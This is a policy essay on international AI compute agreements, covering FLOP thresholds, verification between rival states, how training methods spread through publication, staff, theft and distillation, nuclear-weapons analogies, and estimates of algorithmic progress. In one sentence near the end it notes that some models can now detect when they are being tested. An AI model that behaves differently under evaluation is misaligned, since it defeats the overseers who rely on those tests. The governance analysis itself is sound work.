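# Algorithmic progress and research know-how in AI agreements: what can be verified and constrained

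## What a compute agreement limits and what it leaves free

Most proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit computing power, or "compute". A compute limit caps either the amount of calculation that may go into building one AI system or the number of chips that a country or company may use. Inspectors can count chips, but the strength of an AI system also depends on methods, which they cannot count. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a given amount of computation produce a more capable model, so a fixed compute limit allows stronger systems every year.

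A compute agreement can constrain the use of software progress in large training runs. Whether it can also constrain the progress itself depends on where better methods come from and how much of the work behind them a suspicious foreign government could see.

### Compute, algorithms and data

AI developers work with three technical inputs, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls the "AI triad": data, algorithms and compute. Data is the raw material, such as text and images, from which a system learns. Algorithms are the instructions that determine the system's structure and how it learns. Compute is the hardware that carries out those instructions on the data, and the work that hardware does. To combine the three, a team needs know-how, which consists of published methods, secret methods, and skill that is hard to write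 down.

Within limits, one input to AI development can substitute for another. The standard example is the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models are based on. Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used amounts of data and compute similar to those available before. The design still greatly increased the capability that developers could get from a chip, and monitoring hardware shipments in 2017 would not have revealed the advance.

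An idea of this kind is also a nonrival good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others. Someone in Shenzhen can use a chip in a Texas data centre only by renting it remotely (a complication discussed below), but the design of the Transformer was available in both places on the day it was published.

### How to count a training run

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. A training run is this whole process, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

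There is a simple rule of thumb for the total. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the program works out how to adjust it. So

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

GPT-3, the 2020 model from which OpenAI developed the system behind the first ChatGPT, is a good yardstick for training compute. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Outsiders can calculate this because OpenAI published the details. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues cite GPT-3 as an example of an openness that frontier companies have since largely given up, so outsiders have to estimate the training compute of newer models.

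The best-known official threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, about 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. It comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to notify the US government of training runs above that size and share their safety test results, but it did not cap the size of runs. Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above the threshold in February 2024. Developers have since passed it, according to outside estimates.

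An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy some 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and an inspector would have a fair chance of noticing it. GPT-3's run would occupy a thousand H100s for nine days, using only a small part of a modern data centre.

A treaty that sets a compute threshold has to distinguish total operations, measured in FLOP, from the speed of a chip or cluster, measured in FLOP per second. The executive order used both, since it also required reports on clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A treaty also has to say which number formats count, and how, because an "operation" is not quite a fixed unit, and chips calculate faster when they store numbers with fewer digits.

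### Four uses for the same chips

A company that builds large models has one stock of chips and divides it among four kinds of work.

| Use | What the chips do | Effect of a cap on the size of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Short training runs and tests that try out research ideas | Little, since most are far smaller than the final run |
| Final training | The long run that produces the model the company will use or sell | Direct |
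| Serving users | Running the finished model to answer requests | None |
| Research agents | Running models that write code, carry out experiments and analyse results for the company | None |

The last two rows are physically the same activity, inference, in which a trained model takes an input and produces an output. Inference takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training on that token takes. GPT-3's training run therefore used as much compute as processing about 900 billion tokens for users, a volume that a popular service soon exceeds. This is why Sastry and colleagues could write that most AI compute goes to inference, even though a single training run uses far more compute than a single answer. They cite an Amazon estimate that inference made up 90% of the workload on its cloud. That estimate is several years old and describes a company that rents computers to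 all kinds of customers, so it is a poor guide to the split inside a laboratory that mainly builds new models.

Inspectors might learn to tell training from inference by metering the chips. They would also need to know who requested a programming task, and why, to tell whether it was for a customer or for the laboratory's own research.

Unlike a cap on the size of a training run, a cap on the total number of chips limits the combined compute for all four uses and lets the party decide which to cut. A laboratory that serves fewer customers can run more experiments. If the experiments go well, its models improve without new hardware, which is software-only progress.

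Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shown on a small scale that a developer can limit one use of compute while continuing others. On 30 November 2026 it disclosed that it had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of the final run, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports, from the notes to the announcement, that smaller-scale research continues inside the company and will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. The company is also testing a rule for research agents. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Safety and security research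 may use it at once. Anthropic can apply such a rule to its own staff because it knows what each job on its chips is for, which a foreign inspector would not know at the start.

### Why proposals fix on chips

The case for regulating compute rests on four properties that Sastry and colleagues identify. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold chips, whereas nobody can take back a published paper. It is also quantifiable, in the units just described, and its supply chain is concentrated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board also stresses that frontier developers cannot do without compute, and that the amount they use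 in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

These are good reasons, but some are more durable than others. The concentration of chip supply is the most exposed to politics, because every restriction on chip sales gives the excluded country a motive to make its own. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy while it tried to build its own supply. He thought that effort was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Exclusion is also incomplete, because a developer who cannot buy chips can rent them in another country. The UN board lists this among the ways around any check based on where the hardware is.

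The deeper difficulty is that people worry about capability, and Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a high-level proxy for it. They put algorithmic and hardware progress first among the limits on feasibility, ahead of evasion and of narrow systems that are dangerous despite using little compute. They conclude that regulators would have to revise the thresholds over time. That is sensible for one government regulating its own companies, but rival states would have to negotiate each revision.

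### Verification between states that distrust each other

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use "verification" to mean any process by which the members of an agreement can judge whether the others are complying. A state can do some of this without permission, by studying satellite images or using spies. The rest is cooperative, with one state (the Prover) trying to show that it is complying and another (the Verifier) assessing whatever evidence it can get. In most arms-control settings, each state plays both roles.

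Verification matters because two states that both prefer mutual restraint may still race if neither can tell whether the other is holding back. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which became possible after negotiators found new ways to check on missiles. But proving compliance can reveal secrets. A state that runs military intelligence work on its AI chips will not let a rival see what the chips are doing.

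Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. One version of their scheme combines special-purpose monitoring hardware inside data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to run checks without exposing private data. The UN board, however, reports no consensus that monitoring built into hardware would work between states. Expert views range from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. For the nearer term, the board suggests that developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and that companies renting out computing power check for that notice before granting access to large amounts of it. At first, this would apply only to large training runs.

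Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that algorithmic progress may be rapid, and they design verification that should survive it. It would survive in the sense that monitors would still count operations correctly, but what developers could achieve with a given number of operations would change. Few proposals try to restrict algorithmic research itself, though a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid some of it.

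### Where matters stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force limits the size of training runs, the number of AI chips a state may operate, or research into AI methods. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communication about AI incidents. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

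After that meeting Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, records Beijing's objections. The United States therefore already controls compute, but it does so unilaterally against a competitor, without a matching limit on itself.

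Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to win support for a "Manchester Accord" on human control, incident reporting and independent evaluation of models. According to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the proposal does not aim to stop AI development.

The more specific ideas have come from the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the training delay, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down under US legislation. His outline includes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model may help to build its successor. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. Regulators would block the training or deployment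 of models that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, also proposes capability thresholds, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Fist and colleagues, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, come closest to addressing research directly. If automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work, though they are not certain that the benefits of such pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

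A capability threshold has a clear advantage over a compute limit because it applies whether a developer reached that capability with more chips or with better methods. But testing requires access to the model, and a rival government that can photograph a data centre from orbit cannot test a model it does not know exists. A threshold also takes effect only once there is a model to measure, so research that makes the next training run more productive can continue without breaching it.

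## What traces algorithms and know-how leave, and how they spread

A better training method can take a laboratory months of work and thousands of failed experiments to find, but an employee can then explain it to a rival in one conversation. Economists studied inventions that are expensive to develop and cheap to copy long before language models existed. Their explanation of why firms struggle to keep such inventions to themselves also accounts for much of the difficulty inspectors face.

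### Why owners cannot fully keep an idea

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treats invention as the production of information. Sending information often costs very little, so an inventor who sells it to one customer creates a competitor who can reproduce it. Legal protection helps only in part, because using information in production tends to reveal it and employees take it with them when they change firms. Legal protection also requires defining where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a metal resists high heat, and a second inventor who then tests chemically related metals is using that discovery without copying anything.

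Anyone drafting a ban on a training method would face the same problem of definition. Arrow's paradox about buyers of information also applies to inspectors. A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. A foreign inspector may have to learn a laboratory's secret method to judge whether an agreement allows it, and the laboratory cannot make him forget it afterwards.

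Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of economic growth on these properties. He describes technology as both nonrival and partially excludable, which means that its owner can keep some people from using it, but not everyone. Computer code is one of his examples, since an owner can protect it with copyright or encryption. Romer writes output as F(A, X), where A stands for designs and X for things that can be in only one place at a time, such as factories and workers. Doubling X doubles output,

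F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X),

because the second factory can use the first factory's design. If better designs raise output, doubling both more than doubles it:

F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X).

Paul Romer's 1990 paper "Endogenous Technological Change" gives the example of a company that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With 20,000 hours, it could have designed a 30-megabyte drive for the same factory. Doubling the design work, the factories and the workers therefore triples the storage produced, because both factories can use the better design. In a compute agreement, chips correspond to the factories and workers, and training methods correspond to the design. A cap on chips does not limit improvements in training methods.

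Romer points out that a skill, unlike a design, has to be taught to each person separately. Teaching a second person to add takes as much effort as teaching the first, and someone who can add cannot work in two places at once. AI know-how includes both designs and skills, so the designs spread much more easily than the rest.

### What inspectors can measure

Arms inspectors have mostly looked for objects. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, inspectors told the two apart by measuring their neutron signatures.

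The ingredients of a nuclear weapon are also hard to hide. According to a 1967 estimate published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains declassified US documents, a small country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium if it wanted to produce 50 kilograms of plutonium. Running them would take several hundred people and 100 tons of uranium a year.

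Software "leaves nothing to weigh or count", according to a Help Net Security article on military AI models. The code and weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) of these models give no outward sign of how they will behave. A training method is even harder to detect. A large model fills a file of hundreds of gigabytes and needs chips to run, while a method may fit in a few lines of code or a sentence from one researcher to another.

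### Publication, open models, staff and theft

Publication reaches the most people and is the only channel that informs rivals and inspectors at the same time. According to Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), if the groups capable of frontier research neither published nor leaked their methods, others would have to learn from the open-source community, which he describes as "perhaps several months behind the frontier". Scher also notes that algorithmic secrets are hard to secure because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

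Developers of open models publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, examine its structure and train it further. The weights are the result of the training run, so people who download them do not have to repeat the developer's computation or research. They do not get the training data or the recipe unless the developer publishes those too.

Staff who change employers can take with them both explicit methods and tacit skill, including a memory of what failed. The eight people who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer had all left Google by 2023, most of them to found or join AI start-ups. Former OpenAI employees, including some who had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. Outsiders can follow such moves through public profiles and company announcements, but cannot see which ideas the staff took with them.

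Know-how can spread through theft, as it did from the atomic bomb project. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the wartime bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, met a Soviet courier in Santa Fe and gave him a description of the plutonium bomb with a detailed diagram (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). Stealing an AI method may only require remembering it, whereas stealing a model's weights requires moving a very large file out of a building or network. US prosecutors have brought trade-secret charges over AI technology, but Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state.

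### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

A rival can also learn from a product without seeing how its maker built it. The clearest case in AI began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. It also published charts in which results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

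DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights and a paper describing the method.

The paper starts with an experimental version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a large language model that it had already trained and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, mainly in mathematics and coding. The model received a reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format. It had no human-written solutions to imitate. For each problem it wrote a group of answers, and the training program gave each answer a score:

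score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. A programmer can write the scoring rule in one line of code.

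On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71% during this training. The finished R1, which had further stages of training, reached 79.8%. DeepSeek reported 79.2% for o1 on the same test.

Rivals could learn from o1 that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning worked at large scale and kept improving results. That knowledge alone is valuable, because a laboratory will spend far more on an approach it knows can succeed. But DeepSeek had published its scoring rule in February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, and outsiders do not know when it began work on R1. The 130 days between the o1 preview and R1's release may therefore overstate or understate how long DeepSeek took to learn from o1.

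After DeepSeek published, the method spread faster still. Within days, a team led by Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect with a small model that learned to solve a number game. The team put the cost at under $30. The small model did not come close to o1 in general ability, because R1's results also depended on the large, expensive model DeepSeek had started from.

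### How far open models trail closed ones

A broader measure of spread is how long it takes for an open model to match the performance of a closed one. In late 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated this lag at roughly a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so comparing them shows only roughly how much the gap narrowed. Scher's mid-2026 figure of "several months" is a judgment rather than a measurement.

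Such figures describe only released models, so if a company uses a stronger model internally for half a year before releasing it, the true lag is half a year longer than measured. Benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities, if their developers train towards the tests more than others do. The lag also doesn't show how an open developer caught up. It may have found the method on its own, read about it, hired someone who knew it, or trained on a closed model's answers. The difference matters for an agreement because secrecy inside the leading companies would slow a developer that relies on leaks but do little to slow one that makes its own discoveries.

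### Distillation

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also distill a company's model by sending it many questions and training on the answers, though most leading companies forbid this in their terms of service.

DeepSeek's R1 paper indicates how much distillation can transfer. DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, as it had trained R1-Zero, and the model scored 47% on the AIME problems. DeepSeek then trained a fresh copy of the open model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated with the help of its larger model, and this copy scored 72.6%. For a model of this size, training on a stronger model's examples therefore worked better than the reinforcement learning that had made the stronger model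 good.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. That month OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a committee of the US Congress.

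These are claims by companies about their competitors. Anthropic can count accounts and exchanges on its own servers, but it cannot see how the other laboratories used the answers or how much their models improved as a result. The alleged volume would be large enough to matter. Sixteen million exchanges is twenty times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, although an exchange is not necessarily a useful training example.

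Unlike the other channels, distillation gives the copier behaviour that someone else used computation and research to develop, and the copier may learn little about how to produce it. Distillation also leaves records with the company that serves the model, which can look for many accounts sending similar questions. An inspector would depend on that company to look and to report what it found.

### Copying and using

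The history of nuclear weapons nevertheless offers a serious argument that AI know-how could be controlled. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building a nuclear bomb takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft.

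Their history of Los Alamos, reprinted in MacKenzie's book, shows how much work can be needed to turn an idea into a working device. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by April 1943. The first plans for the laboratory provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. In 1944 the laboratory had to abandon a simpler plutonium design after learning that plutonium from reactors emitted too many stray neutrons. Its staff also had to learn how to shape the metal, cast explosives without cracks and set off detonators almost simultaneously.

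*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that the Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to build the bomb than the United States had. Soviet physicists had Fuchs's description and Stalin's full support, but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain was slower too, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but maintain that the missing skills also mattered.

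### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to learn whether a few capable physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. The Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might be next to get the bomb, tested design separately from the problem of obtaining materials.

David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both with new doctorates and no weapons experience, began work part-time. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could ask the laboratory's experts for calculations and simulated test results, but only in writing, so that the experts' reactions wouldn't reveal whether they were on the right track. The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a more interesting challenge than the simpler uranium gun. They had a first complete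 design in December 1965 and a final one in December 1966. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reports three person-years of work over two and a half years.

The experiment succeeded. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", and the National Security Archive says the expected explosion was on the same order as Hiroshima's. This is strong evidence that secrecy about the basic design would not stop a capable country, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary team could do. Frank said the three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, and he doubted that just any three physicists would have managed it. They also had two decades of published research, the use of Livermore's computers, and the knowledge that a bomb was possible.

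The physicists built nothing, and the historical blog post *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) stresses how much work remained, from producing the plutonium to casting the explosives and assembling the device safely. The result is therefore compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, which is mostly about the steps between a drawing and a weapon. Practice also mattered in the design work. In late 1965 the physicists thought they needed another "month or two", but they spent a further year, and their own account in Frank's report says the extra calculations led them to a completely new level of understanding.

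### How far this carries over to code

The gap between a design and a working product is much smaller in software than in hardware. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge, which includes anything that people can store and transfer in computer files. Training code fits that definition. Fuchs's diagram contained no finished components, whereas someone who downloads R1's weights has the finished product. Someone who copies a working training program has most of the production process, but still needs chips, data and people who can keep the program running.

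The remaining skill is largely judgment about scale. Scher notes that AI practitioners report that many ideas do well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Weapons designers had a similar problem. Their simulation programs had up to a million lines of code, but the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs did not replace human judgment. The designers corrected the programs using results from real explosions, and considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield was within 25% of it.

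Like a nuclear test, a large training run shows whether small-scale predictions were right. But a laboratory can record every step of the run and repeat parts of it, and researchers can also learn from cheaper runs. AI researchers should therefore be able to rebuild lost skill faster than bomb designers could. R1 also supports this, though it is one success by an experienced team, and laboratories seldom publish failed attempts to copy a method.

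If this is right, a limit on chips also somewhat slows the spread of know-how, because newcomers need computation to practise. A long halt might erode the skill of existing teams, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected of weapons designers, though the papers, code and weights would survive. AI systems that can do research would weaken the argument further. Romer treated skill as rival because it belongs to a human body, but a skill stored in a model's weights can run on as many machines as there are chips for it.

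### The traces that remain

Methods are nearly invisible, so inspectors would have to look for the work of finding and using them, which still requires people. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI, though the figure could be anywhere from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American weapons designers at a few dozen. There are far more AI researchers, but still few enough for governments to track many of them, as long as humans do most of the research.

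Experiments need computation, but often very little. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the methods used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods had required less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total, roughly 1/300 of the computation used to train GPT-3. Scher regards clusters of that size as effectively undetectable. Researchers testing whether an idea holds at larger scale need more chips, which makes them easier to find.

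Researchers also keep records, because research is hard to do without writing down ideas and results. An inspector who knows which building or server to search can get dates and names from notebooks, code histories and experiment logs. Publications are easier to obtain. The International Atomic Energy Agency already analyses open scientific literature for signs of nuclear work, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer well to AI. Analysing publications would catch researchers who openly defy a ban, and perhaps some careless ones, but it would miss a disciplined secret project, which would not publish.

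The remaining trace is what finished models can do. If a model becomes much more capable without more chips or better data, its developer has probably improved its methods. Testing for this requires access to the model and a reliable forecast of how capable the known inputs should have made it. Researchers do not yet have such a forecast, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain in capability as grounds for further investigation, not proof of a violation.

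## Setting a compute limit while algorithms improve

People who propose a compute limit usually pick a number of FLOP that they think is too small to reach some dangerous capability. To choose well, they need to know how fast better methods reduce the computation that the capability takes. Published estimates of this rate range from about 1.6 to about 60 times a year. Some of that spread is uncertainty, but the high and low figures also measure different things.

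### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance:

gain = FLOP with the old method ÷ FLOP with the new method, at equal performance.

Suppose the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a gain of 4. If the gain is the same in larger runs, a developer who uses the new method under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can do what would have taken 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one.

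*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain from a new training method as a function f(C), where C is the number of operations used to train with the old method. The new method matches the old one's result using C ÷ f(C) operations. If f(C) is the same for every C, a small test reveals the gain for runs of all sizes. If f(C) grows with C, the method is a scale-dependent innovation, and a small test understates the gain in a large run.

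The gains of separate methods also do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. An inspector who multiplied the gains from a list of published improvements would overestimate how much a developer could gain by combining them.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 language model results on two standard bodies of text, spanning 2012 to 2023, and fitted formulas relating performance to model size, amount of data and date. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times a year, which most people round to three.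 The gain over the whole period was about 22,000 times. Growth in compute contributed even more to performance than better methods did.

This figure is now best treated as a historical estimate, because it covers only pretraining and stops before reasoning models. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still took its range of two to six times a year from a 2024 study. That study's model also assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one date. One of the model's creators acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower as a result. A recalculation with newer data kept the central estimate at three times a year but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

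A second attempt, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, covers a much wider range of abilities. The team took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. With k fixed, they could work out b for every other model and see how fast it rose. Their averages were k = 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

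Only three model families had enough data to estimate k, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Depending on the family, the central estimate is a factor of 4, 5 or 20 a year, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and Denain's team distrusted the highest estimate, from Llama 3.1, but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their date rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

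The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median slope implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 each year. An average that gives more weight to scores with better data is 57, which the title rounds to 60.

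The slopes for individual levels range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, so they should be averaged with caution. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, a model that used far less compute reached the same level, although nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week. A critic of Aaron Scher's LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the result. When Scher recalculated without them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer number to use. Scher expected 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

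Epoch AI reviewed the literature, and its best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimate includes gains made after pretraining.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Progress at the frontier concerns capabilities that no model has yet, and it depends on how much further the best developers get with the compute they have because their methods have improved.

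Catching up has some advantages, because a follower can distill the stronger model and already knows that the goal is achievable. In one of Scher's examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released 7.5 months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from, but better methods may be worth more there if extra compute brings diminishing returns. Frontier progress is also harder to measure, because researchers have to estimate how well an old method would have done with far more compute than anyone ever gave it.

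According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the compute behind frontier models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period studied, while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times more efficient. Yet the compute required for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a limit that holds back an average laboratory may not hold back the best one. The study leaves out reasoning models.

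An agreement has to allow for both catch-up and frontier progress. Developers have already trained models with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and those models would still exist after a limit took effect. Catch-up rates are therefore the better guide to how soon existing capabilities would become available below the limit. To surpass the capabilities of today's best models, developers under a limit would have to rely on frontier progress, which is probably slower.

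### Progress that needs larger training runs

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablation experiments, replacing one component of a modern system with an older version and measuring how much more computation the system then needed. The components included the positional encoding, which tells the model where each word stands in the text, and the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training. Most of the newer versions reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. The combined gain in small runs was the 7.9-fold mentioned above, even including the switch to the Transformer. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each token, brought the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor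 of about 290 unexplained.

The team then tested whether the gains grow with scale. Before the Transformer, the standard design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one token at a time. The researchers trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tracked the part of the prediction error that better training can remove. With more compute C, this error fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. If both are to reach the same error, the Transformer's gain must grow as

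C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28,

so each tenfold increase in the size of the run nearly doubles its advantage. Within the range of the experiments the gain rose from 7.9 to 29. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it to about 77 for the large runs of 2017. Undoing the main refinements made to the Transformer since 2017, by contrast, barely changed the exponent.

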